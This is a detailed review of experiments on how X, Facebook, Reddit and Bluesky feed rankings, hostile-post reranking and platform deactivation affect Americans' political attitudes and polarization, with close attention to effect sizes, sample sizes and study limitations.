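### Why follows outlast the algorithm

The proposed explanation for the lasting effect has four steps:

1. The algorithm shows a user posts from accounts the user does not follow, including conservative activists.
2. The user follows some of these accounts.
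3. When the user switches to the chronological tab, posts from these accounts still appear, because that tab shows everyone the user follows.
4. The user's opinions therefore stay where the algorithm moved them.

Zhuravskaya calls this a ratchet effect, after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn in one direction only. The evidence for the steps varies.

The feed data support the first step. The evidence for the second comes from 2,387 participants who let the researchers see whom they followed. Among those who had started on the chronological tab, switching the algorithm on increased follows of conservative accounts by 0.17 SD (interval from 0.03 to 0.31) and of conservative activists by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32). It did not significantly affect follows of liberal accounts or news outlets. These estimates come from only 556 people, all of whom were willing to share their account names, and the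 lower ends of the intervals are close to zero.

To test the third step, the researchers compared the chronological tabs of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic tab with those of people who had never switched. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the first group (interval from 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference in the first survey, before anyone's feed had changed. A person's chronological tab depends only on whom they follow, so this is good evidence that new follows carry over to it. But the sample is small. The second survey had 599 extension users, and if they resembled the whole sample, only about 150 had started on the chronological tab.

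The fourth step, that the effects persist after the algorithm is switched off, is an inference. The people who had switched the algorithm on were still using it when the researchers surveyed them, and the researchers never had them switch it off to see whether their opinions reverted. They infer persistence from a different group, long-time users of the algorithm who kept their opinions and follows when they lost it. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release, describes the effects as "shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed", which is a stronger claim than the design supports.

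Long-time users' opinions could also have lasted even without the influence of the accounts they followed. Someone who has come to believe over several years that crime is the country's biggest problem may keep believing it for seven weeks without seeing another post about it. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing the follows as well, for example by paying people to unfollow accounts the algorithm had recommended.

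Other studies support the idea that the accounts people follow matter. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, found that the algorithm made feeds slightly more right-leaning, but that whether an account followed mostly left-leaning or mostly right-leaning accounts made about 13 times as much difference. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), an experiment during the 2024 campaign, young American adults who were paid to follow progressive-minded video creators moved left in their policy attitudes. New follows can therefore change opinions in either direction. If X's algorithm had led people to follow mostly liberal activists, it might have moved them left.

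### Whether this explains Meta's null result

Gauthier and colleagues argue that Meta's experiment found no change in political attitudes because it tested only the switch from a ranked feed to a chronological one. Most of its participants had probably used the ranked feed for years, so they resembled the X users who lost the algorithm. Neither experiment found a change in attitudes among these users. The X study had different funders and its researchers worked without the company, which makes it less likely that Meta's involvement explains its null result.

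The argument works less well for affective polarization, the outcome that drew most attention in Meta's experiment. On X, even switching the algorithm on did not change feelings toward the parties, so the experiment found no effect that could have persisted. Persistence could explain why opinions on issues did not change on Facebook, and perhaps also why slower changes in feeling, built up over many years, did not reverse.

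Facebook's feed in 2020 also drew mainly on friends, groups and Pages that users had already chosen, so it would have given people fewer strangers to discover and follow than X's did. Its ranking showed people less politics than a chronological feed, whereas X's showed them slightly more (50 percent of posts, against 47). Because of these differences, the effect might have been different or smaller even if someone had switched Facebook's algorithm on for new users. Gauthier and colleagues say that other platforms need experiments of this kind.

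### How far to trust the results

All four experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) described the study as rigorous or sound. The weaknesses they and the researchers discuss mostly concern the 1,206 people who started on the chronological tab, because every significant effect on opinion comes from that group.

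One problem is the sample size. For the combined opinion index, the estimated effect of switching the algorithm on had a standard error of about 0.043 SD, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.12 SD. The experiment found an effect of almost exactly that size, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller. The researchers did not formally calculate the sample they needed and took as many people as their budget allowed.

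People on the chronological tab had chosen it, while others had mostly kept the default. The chronological users were slightly older, used X more often, and were more likely to be white (82 percent against 77), to have a college degree (63 against 56) and to use X for hard news (73 against 68). Differences between the two groups might therefore explain the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and still found the asymmetry. They acknowledge that this can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control over what one sees. People with that trait might react more strongly to an unfamiliar feed.

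Many of these people had probably used the algorithm before, since Twitter introduced ranking in 2016 and made it the default. If that earlier exposure had permanently changed their opinions, switching the algorithm back on in 2023 should have had less effect. Perhaps the algorithm had changed under Musk, or perhaps its effects do fade after people leave it, but over more than seven weeks. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Celia Díaz Catalán, an expert at Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that it also cannot show how the algorithm affects someone new to X.

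The experiment's reliance on self-reported compliance is a fairly small weakness. In the second survey, 85 percent of participants said they had used their assigned tab always or most of the time. The researchers could check the setting directly for participants with the browser extension, and 89 percent of them had the right one. Participants who went back to their old tab without reporting it would make the groups more alike and shrink the measured effects. Estimates for participants who said they complied were very similar to those for the full sample.

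About 22 percent of people dropped out between the surveys, with nearly the same share in the algorithmic and chronological groups. People who had to change tabs dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7 percent against 20.9), a difference that Möller found striking but that could be due to chance. The researchers used Lee bounds to calculate how far the results could move if the extra dropouts had been unusually liberal or conservative, and concluded that dropout did not explain their findings.

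A harder limitation to overcome is that all the participants were regular American users of X, surveyed during one summer. Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects on people who use X rarely. Walter Quattrociocchi, another of the experts at Science Media Centre Spain, thinks ranking by engagement could favor a different political side in a country with different media and users.

### Owner or engagement

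It is unclear why the algorithm favored conservative posts. X could have tilted it on purpose, or conservative posts could have been better at keeping people on the platform. Quattrociocchi favors the second explanation and sees the shift in attitudes as a by-product of the competition for attention. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because that would require internal records such as logs of changes to the algorithm.

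Zhuravskaya saw indirect signs that right-wing posts are more engaging. The algorithm promoted activists on both sides, and liberal ones gained slightly more space in the feed, yet only conservative ones gained followers. Since the algorithm gave users more chances to follow both kinds of activist, this difference is evidence about whom they wanted to follow. But it does not rule out that the algorithm was also deliberately tilted, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) supports the earlier finding that the ranking gave Musk's account disproportionate exposure.

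The experiment ended about a year before Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024. Timothy Graham, of Queensland University of Technology, and Mark Andrejevic analyzed engagement with prominent political accounts around that date. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent and reposts by 238 percent, much more than for other accounts, and right-leaning accounts became more visible than progressive ones. Graham takes this as further evidence of bias in X's algorithm. But a gunman shot at Trump the same day, and public attention to Trump and his supporters would have surged under any ranking.

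### Later evidence and changes at X

The experiment appears to have no published replication or independent reanalysis so far, although the researchers have released de-identified data. Later audits have supported its findings about content. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 X accounts for 24 days from Election Day 2024. A language model controlled each account as one of 14 fictional personas, choosing which posts to like and whom to follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed these accounts more political, toxic and right-leaning posts, but did not significantly increase left-leaning ones. It reduced left-leaning posts for right-leaning personas. The audit can't test the algorithm's effect on attitudes because software personas have no opinions to change.

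Another study compared both feeds of 715 American users and asked them about their basic values. X's algorithm tended to show people posts that conflicted with those values, and such posts drew more replies, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026). This fits the 2023 jump in conservative posts in Democrats' feeds, and suggests that the jump may have come from Democrats arguing with these posts rather than being persuaded by them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, who said that the algorithm does not treat all types of engagement equally.

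X appears not to have responded publicly to Gauthier and colleagues. IT之家 reported in August 2026 that X had issued no formal response to the study of users' values either. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had since changed the algorithm and cut recommendations of rage bait to about a tenth of their earlier level. No public data supports this claim. X had already published new ranking code in January 2026, and it was built on an AI model that learns from users' reactions. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that such a model could favor right-wing posts without anyone instructing it to, because it learns that anger keeps people on the platform. Nobody has yet switched the new algorithm on for a random group of users and measured their opinions.

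## Experiments that reranked feeds to reduce hostility

Switching off a platform's ranking changes many things about a feed at once, and downranking like-minded sources hardly changed how much hostility people saw. During the 2024 presidential campaign, two research teams tested the effect of hostility more directly by reordering people's own feeds without the platforms' help. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down or up on X for a week. Stray and colleagues compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. Both teams reduced affective polarization slightly, though the confidence intervals for both results come close to zero.

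### How a browser extension reorders a feed

When someone opens X on a computer, the web page asks X's servers for posts. The servers reply with a batch of about 35, including five ads, which X has already ranked, and the page displays them. A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a browser such as Chrome, and it can step in between the reply and the display. The one that Piccardi and colleagues built worked in four steps:

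1. The extension caught the batch before the page displayed it and sent it to the researchers' own server.
2. A small, fast language model on that server picked out the political posts, including those about social issues and current events.
3. GPT-3.5, a larger model, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post.
4. The server reordered the batch according to the answers and sent it back, and the page displayed it as if it had come straight from X.

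The small model was trained to recognize political posts using about 45,000 examples labeled by GPT-4, and its answers mostly matched those of human raters on a test sample. The server stored each post's score, so a popular post needed scoring only once. If GPT-3.5 took more than eight seconds, the server counted the answer as no, so the system probably missed a few hostile posts.

Processing the posts added about three seconds the first time someone opened the feed. The control groups' posts went through the same steps but came back in their original order, so that the delay would be the same for everyone and wouldn't skew the comparison.

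About 74 percent of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, with similar shares in every group. A program trained to guess from participants' comments whether their feed had changed did no better than chance. Participants are therefore unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Martin Saveski, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the tool gives independent researchers a power that only the platforms had before. In 2020, Meta refused to let its academic partners test new ways of ordering the feed. Researchers who use an extension depend less on such permission, but these extensions do not work in phone apps, where most social media use happens.

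### Which posts counted as hostile

Piccardi and colleagues took their definition from an earlier study that had tested 25 ways of reducing partisan hostility. It measured eight attitudes that its researchers considered harmful to democracy:

- dislike of people in the other party
- support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that favor opponents
- support for violence against people in the other party
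- support for candidates who would ignore democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have contact with people in the other party
- dismissal of facts that favor the other side

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the scored attitudes. Dislike, distrust, reluctance to have contact and dismissal of facts tended to appear together, so a scornful post could qualify without endorsing anything undemocratic.

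Before the feeds changed, 32 percent of the posts that participants saw were political. A third of those, or about one post in ten overall, were hostile. Hostile posts were slightly more common in Republicans' feeds (34 percent of political posts) than in Democrats' (29 percent). A platform that adopted this rule would demote somewhat more of what Republicans see, and some of them would probably call that bias. Chenyan Jia, another of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team was careful not to remove any posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

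### A week of calmer or angrier feeds on X

The team recruited participants through two survey companies between July 7 and August 14, 2024, and paid them $20 each. All were Democrats or Republicans who used X in a desktop browser. The extension scrolled through each candidate's feed and counted the political posts. The researchers turned away about a quarter of the candidates because less than 5 percent of their feed was political. In the end, 1,256 people completed the study, two-thirds of them Democrats.

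These people took part in two separate experiments, each with its own control group. In the reduced-exposure experiment (727 people), the server moved hostile posts down the feed by a distance that depended on their position and score. For example, a post in third place with a score of 5 fell 150 places (3 × 5 × 10), so only people who kept scrolling would reach it. In the increased-exposure experiment (529 people), the server inserted roughly one hostile post for every 30 posts, at random positions. It chose from posts that X had recently shown to other participants of the same party, so a Democrat would mostly have seen more attacks on Republicans. In both experiments, the server left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven.

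The table compares each treatment group with its control group. Feelings and emotions are measured on scales from 0 to 100, and 95 percent intervals are in parentheses.

| Outcome | Hostile posts downranked | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
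| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

These effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger and sadness were short-lived. In the survey after the experiment, people with altered feeds did not report feeling angry or sad significantly more or less often than the control groups.

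The survey taken after the experiment measures people's attitudes better than the questions in the feed do. Those questions appeared in yellow boxes that looked like posts, next to where a hostile post was or would have been. In the reduced-exposure experiment, control participants had usually just scrolled past a hostile post when they reached the question, while treated participants had not. Some of the 3.24-degree difference between their answers is therefore a reaction to a single post seen seconds earlier.

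The effects measured after the experiment are less certain than the number of participants suggests. The main analysis left out people who had not answered any questions in the feed, so the 2.11-degree estimate comes from 622 people and the 2.48-degree estimate from 468. With everyone included, the effects shrink to 1.87 degrees (0.05 to 3.69) and −2.24 degrees (−4.40 to −0.08). The researchers planned for a 95 percent chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but their standard errors were about one degree, which gives only an even chance of detecting an effect of two degrees. The true effects are therefore probably somewhat smaller.

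Two separate groups of people moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If adding and downranking hostile posts have equal and opposite effects, the combined estimate is about 2.3 degrees, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.8.

The effects were about equal even though the experiments changed feeds by different amounts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Downranking therefore removed around 15 hostile posts a day from view, while the other experiment added only about four. The added posts may have had more impact because the server chose them from the 100 most hostile available. The similarity could also be due to chance, since both intervals are wide. Either way, the results do not show how the effect depends on the number of hostile posts.

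Seeing far fewer antidemocratic posts for a week made participants feel warmer toward their opponents. Piccardi and colleagues also asked about the other seven attitudes, including support for undemocratic practices and for partisan violence, but found no significant change in any of them after correcting for the number of tests.

In the November 2024 version of the paper, neither experiment significantly changed engagement, including time spent on X, likes and reposts. People shown fewer hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in their control group (P = 0.10). People shown more hostile posts spent 41.3 minutes, compared with 44.4 in their control group. The study was too small to detect a loss of a few percent, which would matter to a company. In the ordinary feeds of the first three days, users liked hostile posts less often than other political posts (4.6 percent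 of those they saw, compared with 5.2 percent).

*Science* published the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought the study helped explain the mixed results of earlier experiments. In the expert's view, changing the political mix of people's feeds often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. The expert also warned that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the election. The recruitment period included the shooting at Trump and Biden's withdrawal from the race.

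The researchers note that they did not test whether the effect lasts. They argue that this matters less if a platform applies the ranking permanently, but people might get used to a calmer feed, and ten days is too short to tell.

### Five rankings from a competition

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with more kinds of ranking. They held a competition for new rankings, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and a panel of academics judged the entries. Three of the five rankings came from the competition. The researchers chose the other two, which used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that develops tools for detecting online abuse. Jigsaw paid part of the cost of those two.

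The team's extension worked much like Piccardi and colleagues', but it covered three platforms and could also add posts. It left ads and posts without text in place and reordered the rest of the first 50 or so items. To keep waiting times equal, the server returned every feed after half a second, changed or not.

Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 2,729 people to a control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 to each of these rankers:

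- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if Jigsaw's software detected reasoning, personal stories, compassion, curiosity, respect or shared interests in them.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same six qualities but also moved posts and comments down for insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar traits.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict common ideas about the parties, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
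- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics or social issues with ones that GPT-4o mini, a language model, predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, a quarter of them on the left, half in the center and a quarter on the right, matched to topics already in the user's feed. They made up at most 15 percent of the posts.

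The score behind *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* resembles an engagement formula with different ingredients:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of ratings between 0 and 1, and manipulation covers traits such as fearmongering and scapegoating. Suppose a post tells a touching personal story (0.6 for bridging) but blames immigrants for the author's troubles (0.8 for manipulation) and insults them (0.4 for toxicity). Its score is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0, so it ranks below a bland post that scores 0.2 for bridging and 0 for everything else. Both Jigsaw rankers moved a typical post by about 30 percent of the length of the list, or 15 places out of 50.

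These rankers depend on software to recognize such qualities, and how well it did so varied. The researchers dropped a Jigsaw rating for nuance because it mostly picked out long comments. They also did not systematically check the predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like.

The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The two Jigsaw rankers started on September 6. The other three started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on October 21. Participants answered surveys when they signed up, in the week before the election, and in January. By the last survey, most had been seeing altered feeds for three to four months.

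### How much the five rankings reduced polarization

Across all five rankers, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The published standard error implies an interval from −0.051 to −0.003.

Stray and colleagues highlight a 1.5-degree narrowing of the thermometer gap, which is part of that index. That result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its interval runs from a narrowing of 3.0 degrees to a widening of 0.1. It is also a larger effect than the change in the index. The gap had an SD of 35 degrees across participants, so 1.5 degrees is 0.042 SD, whereas the index changed by 0.027 SD, equivalent to just under one degree.

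About half of the reduction in the index seems to have come from people feeling warmer toward the other party, and half from feeling cooler toward their own. Neither change is significant on its own. Someone worried about hostility between the parties may not count the second change as progress.

The next table gives the results for each ranker. The two survey outcomes are in standard deviations and the times are in minutes per day. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5 percent level.

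| Ranker | Polarization | Experience of the platforms | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
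| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging content, meaning posts that people on both sides are likely to value, can improve some outcomes for society, but their results for individual rankers only partly support this. *Uprank Bridging* and *Diverse Approval*, which relied on bridging alone, had the two smallest effects on polarization. The two rankers with significant effects also demoted toxic posts or added news.

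But the differences between rankers may well be due to chance. Each estimate had a standard error of 0.017 to 0.019 SD, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.05 SD, larger than any of the five estimates. The two significant estimates are therefore probably too large, and the other three rankers may have worked almost as well. All five estimates are in the same direction, which is some evidence that a range of changes can help a little.

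The researchers plan to publish separate papers on the individual rankers, as well as a companion study of how many political and toxic posts people saw. Until that study appears, it is unclear how much hostile content these rankings removed.

### Outcomes that did not improve

Stray and colleagues found no significant effects on support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other party, well-being or news knowledge. *Add News* was meant to make people better informed, but its estimated effect on knowledge was slightly negative (−0.089 SD, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.04). The knowledge test had only five headlines per survey, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. General trust in other people rose by 0.06 SD, but it was a preregistered secondary outcome.

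The answers to questions the team placed in people's feeds also did not support the main result. People with altered feeds rated the other party about half a point colder on a 0-to-10 scale than the control group did, but the difference was not significant. Too few people answered for these results to confirm or contradict the effect that Piccardi and colleagues measured in the feed.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers asked them whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 SD (P < 0.01). Most of the decline came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news upsets people, that posts contradicting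 their beliefs are unpleasant, and that the new posts may have pushed out things they valued. The decline was larger among Democrats, at about 0.05 SD.

*Add News* had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but also worsened users' experience the most. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization by almost as much without significantly worsening their experience, which makes it the most promising of the five for a platform.

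Stray and colleagues report that people with altered feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X in their desktop browsers, so the changes are about −7, −11 and +11 percent. Total time on the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

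These numbers may not describe all five rankers, because they are almost identical to the researchers' results for the two Jigsaw rankers combined (−0.37, −0.20 and +0.32). The simple average of the five rows in the table is +0.13 minutes for X, less than half as much. *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by half a minute. Some less hostile rankings therefore seem able to hold people's attention on X at least as well as X's own ranking, but the results don't show that such rankings do so in general.

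### Who took part and who dropped out

Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to find their participants, at a cost of more than $400,000. Participants had to use Chrome on a computer for at least 30 percent of their social media time and agree to let the researchers' software read and rearrange their feeds for several months. They received $5 for each of the two later surveys and a chance to win $500. People who accept such an offer may be unusually trusting or short of money. Of those who stayed, 62 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

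Many people left at each stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey in January | 3,739 |

Nearly half the participants left in the first week. This does little to bias the comparison between groups, because everyone's feed stayed unaltered for at least 14 days, so the new ranking could not have caused them to leave. It does make the sample less typical, since those who left may have been the least patient or the least interested.

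Participants dropping out could have biased the results. For example, if calmer feeds had bored the angriest people into leaving, polarization would have seemed to fall without anyone changing their mind. The researchers found almost equal response rates in the treated and control groups and no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of each, though they could check only the traits they had measured. About 53 percent of participants answered at least one later survey, so the estimates of changes in attitudes rest on about 5,000 people instead of 9,386.

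About a quarter of the people who enrolled in the study by Piccardi and colleagues did not finish, with no detectable difference between the treatment and control groups. A more important limitation is that the study excluded people with little political content in their feeds. Those people see few hostile posts that could be downranked, so the average effect across all X users would probably be smaller.

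Both studies altered feeds only on computers. Stray and colleagues argue that this led them to underestimate the effects, because participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. That is likely, but the size of the underestimate is unknown, and people may use the two devices for different things.

### A result near the edge of significance

Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes. The p-value for polarization is about 0.02, which would not pass a strict correction for ten tests, where the threshold is 0.005. That correction is arguably too harsh, because the researchers designed four of the five rankers specifically to reduce polarization and preregistered the plan to pool all five. It is reasonable to treat the effect as probably real but not firmly established.

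When the team left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the estimate shrank to −0.015 SD and was not significant. The drop may be mostly noise rather than a sign that the rankings worked only on X. Leaving out just the people who had used X for more than five minutes a week gave −0.027 SD, the same as the full sample, and those who used it less can hardly account for the effect.

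Stray and colleagues see a pattern that may be replicable in three similar results, all small and in the same direction: 1.5 degrees in their own experiment, 2.1 degrees on X, and roughly one degree from Levy's news subscriptions. However, the figure for X is a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a narrowing of the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other. If about half of that narrowing came from warmth toward the other party, as the index suggests, the comparable effect is about 0.75 degrees, roughly a third of the effect on X.

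### A related experiment on Bluesky

The three-feed study that Northwestern University described was also an experiment on polarization. William Brady's team ran it on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Between September and December 2024, 2,000 American partisans took part, according to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* on Fabio Giglietto's website.

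After the election, people with the engagement ranking perceived about 4.5 points more dislike of the other party than people with the chronological feed, and about 3.5 points more dislike of their own party. The feed that ranked frequent posters and toxic posts lower did not significantly change animosity. It cut moralizing, emotional posts about the parties by 6 to 7 percent compared with engagement ranking, far less than the 91 percent cut in hostile posts on X.

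Reviewers had warned about this kind of null result before the experiment began. In Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026), one wrote that the planned study could detect effects of 0.10 SD, but that field experiments on algorithms and attitudes usually find much smaller effects and need at least ten times as many people. Another objected that participants would open new anonymous accounts, without the friends and family who are a large part of ordinary social media. Reranking people's own feeds avoids the problem with new accounts, but it still requires a large sample. A simple experiment with a good survey beforehand would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 SD.

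### Do these results conflict with Meta's?

Meta's 2020 experiments found no significant change in affective polarization, although some could have detected fairly small changes. The chronological feed experiment could have detected a change of about 0.04 SD. The experiment on like-minded sources could have detected a change of about 0.02 SD among its participants, and was more precise than the study by Stray and colleagues.

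The results of Stray and colleagues are compatible with the chronological-feed experiment, because their estimate of 0.027 SD is smaller than that experiment could reliably detect. If Meta's estimate was exactly zero with a standard error of 0.0135 SD, its interval would run from about −0.026 to 0.026, which overlaps with Stray and colleagues' interval of −0.051 to −0.003.

The 2.11-degree effect that Piccardi and colleagues found on X looks harder to reconcile with Meta's results, because Meta's chronological-feed experiment could have detected a smaller one. Its detection limit would be about 1 degree if the thermometer's standard deviation were 25 degrees, or 1.4 degrees if it were 35, as in the study by Stray and colleagues. But the two experiments changed feeds by very different amounts. The chronological feed removed about 14 uncivil posts from every 1,000 that people saw on Facebook,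 while downranking on X removed about 97 hostile ones.

If the effect is proportional to the number of posts removed, the X result implies that Meta's chronological feed would produce a change of only 0.3 degrees, far too small to detect. The experiment that added hostile posts suggests a stronger effect per post, since 24 more in every 1,000 made people 2.5 degrees colder. At that rate, the chronological feed would produce a change of 1.4 degrees, which Meta might have detected. Both estimates treat uncivil posts on Facebook as equivalent to hostile political posts on X, but uncivil posts aren't always political. Other changes in the chronological feed could also have offset some of the benefit.

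Even the stronger rate implies an effect of at most a third of a degree for the experiment on like-minded sources, because that experiment removed only about three uncivil posts in every 1,000. Its null result is therefore weak evidence about whether hostile posts polarize people.

The 2.11-degree change on X also does not measure how much X's ranking polarizes people, because switching the ranking off would remove far fewer hostile posts than the extension did. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, the share of political tweets hostile to the other side was only about a sixth lower in the chronological timeline than in the ranked one, compared with a 91 percent cut in the reranking experiment. If the effect is proportional, switching the ranking off would make people about 0.4 degrees warmer toward the other party. The 2023 experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off found no change in affective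 polarization, but it could not have detected a change that small.

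## Experiments in which people left a platform

Instead of reordering the feed, other researchers have paid people to stop using a platform for several weeks. This removes the ranking, the friends' posts, groups and ads it arranges, and the time people spend on them. If social media as a whole quickly made people more hostile to the other party, these experiments should show it more clearly than a change to the feed. Two experiments in the United States found at most a small effect, and one in France found none. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook ended up with worse attitudes toward other ethnic groups.

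### Four weeks off Facebook in 2018

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They recruited through ads shown to 1.9 million people, of whom 2,897 answered the first survey and were randomly assigned. People who left Facebook spent less time online, watched more television alone, and saw more of their friends and family. They also reported higher well-being, knew less about the news and were less polarized.

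*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up involving two of the same economists, found the clearest change in issue polarization, which fell by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not significant.

The drop in issue polarization and the drop in news knowledge may be connected, because people who hear less about politics hold opinions that match their party's less closely. Eckles expected the same connection with the chronological feed. If so, Facebook was making people more partisan partly by informing them, and the change was not simply an improvement.

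After the four weeks, people who had left Facebook used it much less than before and valued it less. This suggests that some of their earlier use was habit, and that how much people use a platform overstates how much they benefit from it.

### Six weeks off Facebook or Instagram in 2020

The follow-up was part of the same Meta project as the chronological feed experiment. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users, and the analysis included 19,857 and 15,585 of them, respectively. All had been using the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. A randomly chosen 27 percent received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before Election Day, and the rest received $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups were paid to leave for the first week, so they had similar experiences of the study, and the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away.

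During those five weeks, 15 to 20 percent of the people paid to stay away used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90 percent of the control group. The researchers scaled up the differences between the groups to estimate the effect of not using the platform at all. For example, the estimate of −0.031 SD for affective polarization on Facebook implies a difference of about 0.026 SD before scaling.

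The table shows the main results, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses. The first four rows are in standard deviations. The last uses a scale on which a vote for Trump counts as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. An asterisk marks effects that were significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
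| Affective polarization | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | about +0.01 (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Political participation | −0.167* | −0.090* |
| Net votes for Trump | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | about +0.01 (−0.012 to 0.034) |

Neither effect on affective polarization is statistically significant, but both are reductions, as critics of social media would predict, and they are almost the same size. If leaving either platform has the same effect and the two samples are independent, the combined estimate is −0.03 SD, with an interval from about −0.053 to −0.008. That makes a small reduction more likely than none. The estimated reduction equals about a year and a half of the rise in American affective polarization, which Allcott and colleagues put at 0.021 SD a year.

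The reduction is also about the same size as the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues measured when they reordered people's feeds on their computers. Both estimates are imprecise, and the two indexes combine different questions, so the similarity may mean little. But leaving a platform may remove some things that soften people's views of the other party, such as posts from friends who vote differently, along with hostile posts. That could explain why quitting did not have a much larger effect than reordering feeds.

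The 2018 fall in issue polarization did not recur. The researchers suggest that voters in a presidential year hear about politics from so many other sources that losing one matters less, or that the result depends on which issues a survey asks about. The 2018 estimate may also have been too large, as statistically significant results from smaller experiments tend to be.

### News, rumors and votes

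Leaving Facebook had a small overall effect on knowledge, partly because two effects worked in opposite directions. People who left were worse at telling real news events from invented ones (−0.098 SD) and slightly better at recognizing misinformation (+0.042 SD), although the second effect was not significant after correction. For example, they were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court, and less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Facebook was apparently spreading both accurate news and misinformation.

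The effect on votes is harder to interpret. Leaving Facebook reduced Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by an estimated 1.16 percentage points, based on self-reported votes. An effect of that size would matter in a close election. The result just missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance, but it held up under worst-case assumptions about who had dropped out of the study.

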